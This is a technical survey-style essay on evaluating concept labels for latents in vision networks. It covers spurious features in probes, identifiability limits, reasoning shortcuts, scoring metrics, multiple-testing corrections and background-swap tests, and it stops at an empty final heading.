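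In this training set, grass is less common in images with horses than in those without. The average s is −0.25 for horses and +0.25 for non-horses, yet grass still raises the probe's score for a horse. This happens because only the images nearest the boundary determine the probe. An analyst who looked for spurious features by computing correlations over the whole set would have expected the opposite error.

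The general proof follows the same idea. Scale the clean probe's weights v so that the nearest images score exactly 1 on their correct side, then rotate the weights by a small angle θ towards a direction in s that separates those images. The length of the weight vector stays the same, and each of the nearest images now scores

cos θ + ‖v‖ β sin θ ≈ 1 + ‖v‖ β θ − θ²/2

where β is the image's position along the new direction, counted as positive on the correct side. For a small enough angle, the gain, which is proportional to θ, outweighs the loss, which is proportional to θ². All other images started with scores above 1, so a small rotation doesn't bring them below it. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin, and the clean probe can't be the one with the maximum margin.

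This result depends mainly on the assumption about the nearest images. If we add one more horse at (1, −0.5), a faint one with little grass around it, any tilt that moves the boundary away from the first faint horse brings it closer to this one, so the clean probe is optimal. Kumar and colleagues prove that when the property feature is a single number, the probe uses s only if this assumption holds. Adding a thousand clear horses on beaches would change nothing, because they are far from the boundary. This is a problem for anyone who trains on standard examples, since the clearest cases are likely to do the least to correct the probe.

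The result also depends on how the probe is trained. Logistic regression, a common choice, approaches the maximum-margin solution on separable data only if it runs indefinitely with no penalty on the weights. A simpler method subtracts the average non-horse from the average horse. In the example, this gives a direction proportional to (2, −0.25), which classifies the new horse correctly. But this direction still uses grass, now as evidence against a horse, so it would miss a very faint horse on lush pasture at (0.1, 1).

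The remaining assumptions mostly make a clean probe more likely, since few real networks are likely to keep horses and grass in separate entries. Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments on text without imposing any of these assumptions. They trained classifiers on data in which a concept, such as the presence of words like "no" and "never", didn't vary, so the classifiers had no reason to rely on it. They then repeatedly trained a probe for the concept and deleted the probe's direction from the activations. With clean probes, the classifiers should have kept their accuracy. When the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation they tried between concept and task, but not when the two were uncorrelated. Enough deletions would ruin any classifier, so the contrast with the uncorrelated case is the strongest part of the evidence.

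### When a search without labels can recover the right concepts

An unsupervised search avoids this trap because it has no labels to fit, but it needs some other reason to prefer one set of directions over another. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that images alone cannot provide one. The paper examined whether a network could learn disentangled latents, each of which follows one of the factors that vary between images.

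Suppose every picture shows a ball whose size z₁ and brightness z₂ vary independently, each following a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with the same spread. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₁ and u₂ also vary independently and follow the same bell curve. Picking them at random and calculating size and brightness from them would produce the same pictures, equally often. A latent that follows size alone is disentangled if the factors are taken to be size and brightness, but a mixture if they are taken to be u₁ and u₂. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), shows more generally that for any set of two or more independent factors, there are alternative factors that fit the data equally well, each of which depends on all the original ones. This resembles Goodman's puzzle about green and grue, but with continuous quantities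 instead of yes/no properties.

Such searches can succeed, but the theorem means that their success depends on assumptions about the data and the model, which an analyst should be able to state. In their experiments, Locatello and colleagues found no way to identify well-disentangled models without labels. Their longer follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

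Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, asked which assumptions are enough to make concepts identifiable in a network that is already trained. They suppose that K factors z generate each image and that the network's activations are a = Dz, for some unknown invertible K × K matrix D. A search returns a matrix M of directions. The factors are identifiable if Ma is guaranteed to equal z, apart from the order and scale of its entries. The table lists the conditions for this guarantee under four methods, including their own two, which come last.

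| Method | What it searches for | What must be true of the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uncorrelated latents along directions at right angles | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances, and encoded at right angles |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Statistically independent latents | Independent, with at most one Gaussian |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | Latents that respond to separate sets of pixels | Each changes its own pixels in any given image |
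| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | Latents whose patterns of pixel sensitivity are at right angles | Patterns of pixel change at right angles, with relative strengths that differ between images |

DMA and IMA also require a network that ignores any change in the image that the factors don't explain.

Correlated factors show why the conditions matter. Suppose a network encodes "amount of horse" and "amount of grass" at right angles, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between them. PCA must return uncorrelated latents, so instead of these two it returns the directions of their sum and difference, which have variances of 1.8 and 0.2. The first latent, "horse plus grass", has a correlation of 0.95 with both horse and grass. Someone who compared it only with horse labels would see a close match and miss that it also encodes grass.

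DMA and IMA don't need uncorrelated factors, but their own conditions are also demanding. The colour of a horse's coat and the colour of the grass usually affect different pixels, so DMA might separate them. But "brown" and "striped" can affect the same pixels of the same coat, and a change in daylight affects the whole picture. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most practical cases don't strictly meet these conditions.

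The tests used generated pictures of simple shapes with six known factors, two of which were made moderately correlated each time. The networks were four kinds of autoencoder, which compress a picture into a few numbers and rebuild it. The score ranged from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that each latent predicted exactly one factor and each factor had exactly one latent. Across twelve combinations of network and correlated pair, DMA or IMA scored higher than PCA, ICA and the network's own axes eleven times. In the case with the largest improvement, the network's own axes scored 0.50, PCA 0.26, ICA 0.57 and DMA 0.64. PCA scored lower than the network's own axes in all twelve.

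The best method changed with the data. For a small classifier trained on the same shapes, ICA scored 0.65 and DMA 0.37 when the factors were uncorrelated. When floor and background colour were strongly correlated, ICA dropped to 0.31 and DMA led with 0.39. Leemann and colleagues could see this because they had generated the pictures. An analyst working with photographs doesn't know the true factors, so can't easily tell which method's conditions hold. When Leemann and colleagues applied DMA to a classifier of bird photographs, one latent ranked the birds from black to white and correlated well with human annotations of the main colour. This result is encouraging, but the photographs had no known factors to compare the latent with.

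These guarantees also assume that there are no more factors than dimensions. Researchers usually use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for many more concepts than dimensions, and the four theorems don't cover that case. The evidence about it comes mainly from planting known features and measuring how many an SAE recovers. Even when recovery is provable, the method finds only the factors that generated the images, which people may not have words for.

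### Right answers from wrong concepts

Training a network on a task may not supply the missing information, even if the network learns to do the task correctly. A car that stops whenever it should may still not recognise pedestrians and red lights correctly. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using systems in which a neural network extracts concepts from an image and fixed logical rules turn the concepts into an answer. Training usually corrects only the answer. A reasoning shortcut occurs when such a system gives right answers that comply with the rules but assigns the concepts wrongly.

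Suppose the rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network whose "red light" concept responds to both, and whose "pedestrian" concept never responds, makes every decision correctly. More training data won't help, even if it includes every combination of pedestrians and lights, because the correct and the faulty network give the same answer each time. The difference appears when the rules change, for example in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The faulty network would treat people in the road as a red light and drive on.

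Marconato and colleagues count the shortcuts for a simple task. Each picture shows two digits, each 0 or 1, and the task is to determine whether they differ. The network could map each of the four possible pairs to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible assignments. The answer stays correct as long as 00 and 11 each become 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 each become 01 or 10. This allows 2² × 2² = 16 assignments, of which one identifies every pair correctly and 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each digit separately and in the same way, the only remaining shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

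Better-chosen examples can also remove shortcuts. Given only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a system could learn to read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both answers right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules this out, because the first new sum fixes the value of 5 and the other sums then fix the remaining digits. Similarly, when testing a horse latent, an image of an empty pasture can rule out the shortcut of detecting the pasture instead of the horse.

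Some researchers instead let the system learn concepts first and match them to human labels afterwards. This works if the system has only reordered the concepts or renamed their values. For example, if it always reports a 4 as an 8 and reports nothing else as an 8, a translation table can correct this. But if it reports two different digits as 6, no table can separate them. Of the 15 shortcuts in the two-digit task, renaming can repair only the 3 that keep all four combinations distinct. The other 12 merge at least two combinations. The "red light" concept that responds to pedestrians is also merged, so even the best available label for it would be wrong.

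Training several systems on the same task and comparing their concepts provides a partial check that needs no concept labels. If the task admits no shortcuts, systems that have learned it perfectly must agree, so disagreement is a warning that some may have learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence, since they may all have learned the same one.

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, but in the worst case this requires labels for every combination of concepts. Another method needs fewer labels. It gives each concept a few labelled examples and uses the average of their activations as a prototype. Marconato and colleagues report a guarantee that one labelled example per concept can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling if the concepts form separate clusters in latent space. In their overview of experiments, however, neither full labelling nor prototypes removed every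 shortcut in a driving task with real images. Prototypes also depend on which examples the analyst picks. If the labelled horses all stand on pasture, the horse prototype will also encode pasture.

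## Scoring a latent against labelled images

The most common way to check whether a latent's name fits is to run labelled images through the network and measure how well the latent's activations agree with the labels. This gives a single score, which makes it easy to compare thousands of latents, but people can easily read too much into it.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this check in *Network Dissection*. They merged several datasets into Broden, which has labels for 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, materials, colours, textures and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". A unit in a convolutional network also has a value for each position in the image, so they could compare where the unit is active with where the concept appears.

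For each unit, the procedure finds the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed across the whole dataset. It then enlarges the unit's coarse activation map to the size of the image, marks the area above the threshold, and compares this area with the pixels labelled, say, "horse":

IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one of them

Intersection over union (IoU) is calculated from pixel counts totalled over the dataset. It is 1 if the unit's active area always coincides with the area labelled with the concept, and 0 if the two never overlap. The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest IoU, and counts as a detector for it if the IoU is above 0.04.

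The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is low, since two equally large areas reach it by sharing only about 8% of their pixels. But the procedure itself keeps scores low. A unit that exceeds its threshold at 0.5% of positions can cover at most a tenth of a concept that fills 5% of all pixels, so its IoU can't be much above 0.1 even if it is active only on that concept. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

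Crowd workers also judged whether the names fitted. For the last convolutional layer of a network trained to classify scenes, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names written by people. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there. The procedure can only assign labels from Broden. It assigned "chequered" to a unit that people had called "windows", and another unit was active on both horses and dogs.

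### Scores that favour names that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined which scores can expose a name that covers too much or too little. They treat the label as a prediction of whether the latent is active. Let A be the set of images on which the latent is active, usually those with the highest activations, and C the set of images with the property. Then:

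- recall is the share of A that has the property, |A ∩ C| / |A|;
- precision is the share of C on which the latent is active, |A ∩ C| / |C|;
- F1 combines the two as 2|A ∩ C| / (|A| + |C|);
- IoU is |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|, now counting images instead of pixels;
- accuracy is the share of all images that are in both sets or in neither.

Many other papers treat the latent as a detector of the property, which swaps the meanings of recall and precision.

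Their example has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A latent is active on the first three, so its correct name is "pet". The table gives the scores of four possible names.

| Name | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

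"Pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" all have perfect precision. The other three scores are all highest for "pet" alone.

Two further scores use the activations themselves, without a threshold. Correlation (Pearson's) is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (n sₐ s_c)

where aᵢ is the activation on image i, cᵢ is 1 if the image has the property and 0 if not, bars mark averages, and sₐ and s_c are the standard deviations. The AUC, or area under the curve, is in its most common form the probability that a random image with the property has a higher activation than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues call this form inverse AUC, and use plain AUC for the version that predicts the latent's activity from the label.

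One study tested 18 scores for how well a latent matches a label, starting from each latent's best or correct labels and making them worse in two ways. The latents included real ones from vision and language models and simulated ones that matched their labels perfectly. The missing-labels test removes half of the positive labels at random to imitate a name that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random false positives until there are twice as many positive labels, to imitate a name that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in over 90% of cases in each test, for both real and simulated latents.

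Five scores passed both the missing-labels and extra-labels tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision–recall curve). Recall failed the extra-labels test because it never fell. Precision failed the missing-labels test because it fell for only 46% of real latents and none of the simulated ones. Both versions of AUC failed one test, and accuracy failed both. The same five scores passed when the researchers replaced the random changes with real subcategories and supercategories of ImageNet classes.

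Scoring fails mostly when a property is rare. Suppose a collection of 10,000 images contains 10 images of horses, and a latent is active on those 10 and on 10 images of cows. As a match for "horse", the latent has an accuracy of 99.9%, because it is wrong only about the cows. A latent that is never active has the same accuracy, but its IoU is 0, while the first latent's is 0.5.

AUC can be misleading when few images show the property. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images show horses, and a latent activates most strongly on 100 empty pastures, then on the 10 horses, then on everything else. Each horse outranks 9,890 of the 9,990 other images, so the AUC is 0.99, even though no horse is among the top 100. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) is much lower. It can be estimated by finding the share of horses among the images ranked down to and including each horse, then averaging the 10 shares,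 which gives 0.05. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports AUPRC for its vision tests because each category is rare compared with all the others combined.

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units whose meaning is known, such as a classifier's output units, which each stand for one class. They scored every pairing of a unit with a label and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored highest. Correlation did best (0.88 out of 1), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and F1 and IoU (0.81 each, since they always produce the same ranking). Recall reached 0.67. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the averages, so adding the same constant to every activation ruined its ranking, even though this doesn't change what the latent responds to. Correlation is therefore the safest choice, though hidden units may behave differently from output units.

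In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues got good results with AUC in a similar test. For three ImageNet classifiers, their method named 73% to 87% of the output units correctly, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. But these units have one value for the whole image, so Network Dissection had no map to compare with a mask. On two networks whose outputs are maps, both methods named at least 95% correctly. The test also suited AUC, because this version of AUC favours narrow names and each output unit stands for a single narrow class. For hidden units, Bykov and colleagues found that the name with the highest AUC was usually a single class, so they added an option to require that a name cover a minimum share of the images.

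### Why the top images are not enough

Researchers often show people the images that activate a latent most strongly and ask whether a name fits them. This measures precision only among the top images. Suppose a latent is active only on brown horses seen from the side. All of its top images show horses, so people will accept "horse" without seeing the white horses on which the latent is inactive. They also don't see the images that activate it weakly. The crowd workers who checked Network Dissection's names saw only the 15 most strongly activating regions for each unit, so their 71% has the same limitation.

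The main reason for this shortcut is cost. Labelling all 50,000 images of a standard test set for one name, with three raters per image, would cost about $600. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reduced this to $0.72 by showing two raters only 90 images. They used SigLIP, a model trained on images and text, to predict which images contain the property, and mostly chose images likely to have a large effect on the correlation. They weighted each image by the inverse of its chance of being chosen, so that the selection would not bias the result. The weights are important. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, correlations computed from an unweighted mix of top images and random ones fell in only 60% of cases in the extra-labels test.

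Raters' mistakes are a bigger problem for rare properties. The crowd workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. In a collection with 10 horses among 10,000 images, a single rater with this error rate would report about 1,300 horses that aren't there. Two raters are better but still not reliable. If 1% of images have the property and both raters say yes, Bayes' rule gives the probability that they are right:

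0.87² × 0.01 / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

The study used this calculation to combine the votes, with either a fixed 1% or SigLIP's guess as the starting probability.

The researchers then scored names from five automatic methods for 200 neurons in two vision models. With the fixed starting probability, the best method's names had an average correlation of 0.18 with neuron activations in one model and 0.15 in the other. Using SigLIP's estimates instead raised these to 0.21 and 0.24. A name with a correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Rater error explains some of the weakness of these correlations, but many neurons probably don't follow any single property closely. The best method was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations. Two newer methods that use language models did worse, which the researchers attribute partly to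 the methods' focus on the images with the highest activations.

### Different images give different names

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues ran Network Dissection twice on the same scene classifier, once with each of two parts of Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 neurons they named, 60 got very different names. Neuron 239 was named "pool table" using ADE20k (IoU 0.07) and "horse" using Pascal (IoU 0.17). Some of these neurons might respond to both things, but the name from one dataset usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off on the other.

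The directions found by probes also changed between datasets. The researchers trained CAVs for 32 concepts on each dataset, and the probes performed reasonably well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two such probes can still agree on many photographs, because activations along different directions are often correlated. These AUCs are therefore not evidence that either direction is the network's own representation of the concept. The researchers suspect that differences between the datasets caused the mismatch. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but 0.5% of ADE20k's.

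One recommendation is to use labelled images that resemble the network's training data. This suits describing how the network usually behaves, but it is less helpful for testing a match. If the training photographs mostly show horses on pasture, similar photographs will too, and a latent that responds to pasture could score well for "horse". *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws new random samples from the labelled collection and checks how often the latent gets the same name. This can reveal a name that depends on a few images, but not one that depends on a pattern throughout the collection.

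Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned whether networks represent the labelled concepts well enough to explain anything. Some methods explain "bathroom" by a toilet or a bathtub, which assumes the network can recognise those objects. The researchers trained linear probes for the concepts and compared the probes' performance with the classifier's performance on its classes, using average precision adjusted for how common each concept or class was. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For a dataset of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the birds' attributes and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, "toilet" 39.9% and "bathtub" 11.1%.

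The comparison somewhat favours the classes, since the whole network was trained to recognise them, while each concept had only a linear probe, often trained on few examples. But it still matters for naming latents, because if no linear probe can find bathtubs reliably, a latent called "bathtub" may well be responding to bathrooms instead.

### The best of ten thousand

A search can also produce a good score by luck. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a latent is active on each photograph. If half of the photographs show horses, the latent agrees with about half of the labels. An analyst who tries 10,000 such latents and keeps the best will typically see the following.

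| Labelled photographs | Average random latent | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 90% |
| 100 | 50% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 56% |

Rare properties have the same problem with IoU. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs show horses, and each latent is active on 10 photographs at random. About one latent in ten will be active on at least one photograph of a horse, which gives an IoU of at least 1/19, or about 0.05. The best of 10,000 latents will typically be active on three, for an IoU of 0.18. Bykov and colleagues raised this concern about the small IoUs that Network Dissection often reports. Counting pixels over thousands of images makes chance overlap much less likely, but some of Broden's labels have as few as 10 images.

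*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found apparent responses because it tested many locations without correcting for their number. The 2025 paper reports a similar test on a language model with random weights. Some directions in the model's latent space still had a "significant" correlation with whether film reviews were positive.

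The simplest remedy is to choose the latent on one set of images and score it on another. A latent that scored well only by chance will then score about 50%. *Beyond SAEs* chooses latents on 50 training images per category and scores them on a separate set. The second set also has to be large enough. Chiaburu and colleagues judged significance on 10 held-out images per unit, and warn that this can miss real but weak relationships.

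An analyst who cannot set images aside can instead correct for the number of latents searched. For a single latent chosen in advance, agreeing with 59 of 100 labels is significant at the usual 5% level, because a random latent would agree with that many less than 5% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 10,000 latents, the threshold is 0.0005%, and the best latent must agree with at least 73 labels. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) applies this correction to pairs of neurons and concepts in a model for tables of data.

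Testing many names for one latent requires the same correction. Bykov and colleagues report a p-value for each name, from a test of whether its AUC differs from 0.5. But they choose the name from 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories, and about 74 of these would pass at the 5% level by chance. Their best names may well survive a correction, but passing at the 5% level is weak evidence for a name chosen from so many.

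A third option is to repeat the entire search on networks with random weights. If b of B such networks yield a best score at least as high as the trained network's, the p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1). If none of 20 random networks scores as high, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%. This comparison accounts for the luck of picking the best score, because every network gets the same search. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of a trained language model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. The trained model's layers may still have contained the information, since even a random network passes on much of its input. For the same reason, a latent for "green" might score well without any training.

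As another baseline, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the trained network's latent space. The rotated layer contained the same information, but its units pointed in random directions. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so chance alone can't explain most of the original matches. This test doesn't show whether the units were named correctly.

### When grass scores as well as horses

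If "horse" and "grass" always appear together in the labelled images, their labels are identical, so no score based on those labels can distinguish a latent that represents one from a latent that represents the other.

Including a few photographs that show a horse without grass, or grass without a horse, does little to reveal that a latent is detecting grass. The grass latent that sorted 90 of the earlier 100 photographs correctly still has an F1 of 0.9, an IoU of 0.82 and a correlation of 0.8 as a match for "horse". That correlation is more than three times the best average in the crowd study.

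The grass latent would also pass the checks against luck. It would score about 90% on new photographs from the same source, and it easily exceeds the 73 correct answers needed after a search of 10,000. It might beat an untrained network as well. The missing-labels and extra-labels tests don't rule out this problem, because they change labels at random, whereas the grass latent's errors all fall on horses without grass and grass without horses. The collection has only ten such photographs, so they count for just a tenth of the accuracy score, even though the grass latent would get all ten wrong.

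## Tests that remove the usual background and other companions of a property

Most collections contain few photographs, such as horses on beaches, that would help show whether a latent that seems to detect horses is actually responding to grass. Researchers can make more by cutting objects out and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did this for 148 kinds of object and found that probes that scored well on ordinary tests did little better than guessing on the new images. Probes they trained without any labelled examples of the object also scored well on the ordinary tests.

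### A horse probe trained without horses

The probes used activations from a layer near the output of ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The photographs came from Broden, the labelled collection used in Network Dissection. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues chose objects that appear in at least 150 images and fill at least 1% of the image area. They trained each probe on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without, and tested it on 100 of each, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

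For horses, the procedure was:

1. Train a standard probe on 50 photographs with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more photographs without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly accepts.
3. Train another probe to tell these 50 false positives from the original 50 photographs without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same new photographs, half of which contain horses.

The standard probes scored 81% on average across all the objects, and the false-positive probes scored 74%. The two directions for the same object had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room. The researchers concluded that a significant part of the standard probes' accuracy comes from spurious features.

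That conclusion depends on what the false positives have in common with horses. The standard probe selected them, so they resemble horses by its criterion. Some may be empty pastures, but others may be cows, and some may even contain a horse that nobody labelled. A probe trained on cows would accept most horses and still reject most of the other test photographs, because few of those show large animals. In the paper's examples, the false positives for "car" show roads and buildings, while those for "dog" show features of other living animals. The researchers count a feature as spurious if it predicts the concept but isn't causally necessary for it. By that definition, roads are spurious for "car", but being an animal isn't spurious for "dog", because a dog has to be an animal.

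The cosine similarity is also hard to interpret, because both probes were trained against the same 50 photographs without horses. Suppose the two directions are A − C and B − C, where C is the average of the shared group and A and B are the averages of the other two groups. If all three groups are random photographs, their averages differ only by chance, and the chance deviation in C appears in both directions. It makes up about half of each direction's squared length, so the cosine similarity is about 0.5 even though neither direction represents anything. The researchers used logistic regression, which gave almost the same directions as this subtraction with 10 training images but different ones with 50, so the exact similarity to expect by chance is unclear. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels would provide that baseline.

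This objection doesn't undermine the accuracy result, because with shuffled labels both probes would score about 50% on new photographs. A probe can reach 74% without any labelled horses, so 81% is weak evidence that a probe responds to horses. But we can't tell from the experiment how much of the 81% comes from grass and how much from legs and fur.

Another of their tests suggests that the standard directions do contain some information about the object. They moved activations along the "dog" direction and checked which of ResNet50's 1,000 classes became more likely. Dog breeds became more likely for about 70% of images, while most other classes stayed near 50%. Some primate classes also became more likely, so the direction probably mixes "dog" with something more general about animals.

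The Broden dataset may be part of the problem. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) report in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* that they abandoned it because probes trained on its images did not generalise well to ImageNet photographs.

### Three measures of dependence on the background

Hard accuracy is a probe's accuracy on test images with new backgrounds. Let m be the object's mask, which is 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere. Each pixel of the new image is then

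x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·r

where x is the original photograph and r is a random one that doesn't contain the object. The horse looks the same as before, but it might now stand in a kitchen.

The segmentation score measures where in the picture a probe's evidence comes from. The activations form a grid of H × W positions with many channels at each, and position p contributes

φ(p) = b/(HW) + Σ v(c, p)·z(c, p)

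to the probe's score. The sum runs over the channels c, z is the activation, v is the probe's weight, and b is the offset, shared equally among the positions. Adding up φ over the whole grid gives the probe's full score. The segmentation score keeps only the positive contributions and takes the share that falls on the object:

S = (sum of positive φ inside the mask) / (sum of positive φ everywhere)

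If a total of 6 falls on the horse and 14 on the grass, S is 0.3. The reported figure is the average over images.

The third measure, augmentation robustness, uses changes that should leave the property alone. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues flipped the pictures horizontally, turned them grey, added noise, or replaced their backgrounds. If Δz is the resulting change in the activations and v has length 1, the measure is

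R = 1 − average of |v·Δz| / ‖Δz‖

R is 1 if the change never affects the latent, and 0 if the activations move only along v.

The table gives averages over five runs. A pooled probe has the same weights at every position in the picture. A mask-trained probe learns from the object's outlines. A difference-of-means probe is the average activation with the object minus the average without it.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
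|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Standard, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Mask-trained | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Mask-trained, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Mix of standard and mask-trained, pooled | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 | 0.968 |

The standard probe beat guessing by 33 points on ordinary photographs but by only 5 on new backgrounds. The mask-trained probe lost just 4 points, but its lead over guessing was small to begin with. Its pooled version started higher and lost 12 points. No probe reached a hard accuracy much above 0.6.

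Hard accuracy counts both missed horses and false detections, and the new backgrounds probably affect mainly the misses. A photograph without a horse has no horse to cut out, so changing its background just gives another photograph without a horse. If the standard probe still rejects 83% of these, a hard accuracy of 0.551 means it accepts only about 27% of the pasted horses. Some of those misses may come from the threshold. If a latent's activation sums evidence from horse and grass, it can be higher for a horse in a kitchen than for an empty kitchen, yet fall below a threshold set on pastures in both cases. Computing the AUC on the pasted images would show how often this happens.

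The test can also miss a latent that follows "horse or pasture". Random backgrounds produce few empty pastures, so such a latent could still get a high hard accuracy. Backgrounds can also introduce look-alikes, since a random photograph without a horse may contain a cow. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for programs that locate objects, avoids look-alikes by using only backgrounds in which no object is detectable.

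The other two measures need baselines. If a probe's evidence were spread evenly over the picture, its segmentation score would equal the object's share of the area, so small objects tend to get low scores. A position in a late layer also depends on a large part of the photograph, so evidence located on the horse may come partly from the grass around it.

A random direction would score about 0.997 for robustness, because this layer has 100,352 activations for a photograph of the usual size. The standard probe scores 0.938, which means that new backgrounds affect it about 25 times as strongly as they would a random direction. Since a meaningless latent can get an excellent score, robustness is informative only for a latent that also detects the property.

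### Missing grass or clumsy pasting

A pasted horse has unnatural edges, and the light on it may not match the light in the kitchen. These flaws, rather than the missing pasture, could cause some of the fall in accuracy.

To check whether pasting itself affected accuracy, Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, also pasted each object back onto its own photograph. A classifier passed if its number of correct answers on 800 images changed by no more than 8. Of the 20 classifiers in the evaluation group, 18 passed on one set of photographs and 14 on another, so pasting alone made little net difference to most of them. The choice of background did affect the accuracy of those 14, which was 50.3% when the kinds of object and background were paired at random and 43.7% with the pairing that had been hardest for a separate group of classifiers.

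Li also compared each background with plain grey, averaging over the classifiers that had chosen the pairing. Accuracy for airplanes fell by 51 points on buildings but by only 4 on clouds. For horses, it fell by 14 points on concrete walls, 9 on grass and less than 1 on trees. The drop on grass is a reason not to assume that grass helps a network recognise a horse, although a pasted square of almost nothing but grass differs from a real pasture.

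In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to unrelated. Every picture was made this way, so pasting alone can't explain differences between them. All 35 models were less accurate when the object and background were less related, with a drop of 9 to 19 points from the most related pairs to the least. The trend remained after controls for the object's position and size and, in a separate sample, for visible edges. For a minority of backgrounds, more often scenes of human life than of nature, accuracy was higher with less related objects.

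Some programs hardly react to a change of background. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), a seal detector missed only 42 of 660 seals pasted into places such as offices and cities.

Pasting alone therefore seems to reduce most networks' performance only a little, although these studies measured the networks' final answers, and a probe trained on 100 images may be more fragile. Pasting an object back where it came from also can't show the effect of mismatched light or perspective. The best evidence about the probes comes from comparing them on the same pasted pictures. The pooled standard probe fell from 0.848 to 0.571. The pooled mask-trained probe started 12 points lower but finished higher, at 0.607. If pasting had just made the objects unrecognisable, it should have hurt both probes.

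A fuller test would use four versions of each photograph: the original, the horse cut out and pasted back in the same place, the horse on another pasture, and the horse on a beach. Any drop in the concept's score from the original to the pasted-back horse comes from the cutting and pasting. A further drop on another pasture comes from the poor fit between the horse and the scene, and a further drop on the beach comes mostly from the missing grass.

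The figures in the table come from a single network, and others may behave differently. In the *Waterbirds* image collection, the type of bird usually matches the background, water or land. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that three newer models, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, didn't seem to pick up this correlation. However, *CHOQOLATE* (2026) cites evidence that CLIP often scores a concept that is absent but suggested by the scene about as highly as one that is present.

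### Roads, corners and the limits of top images

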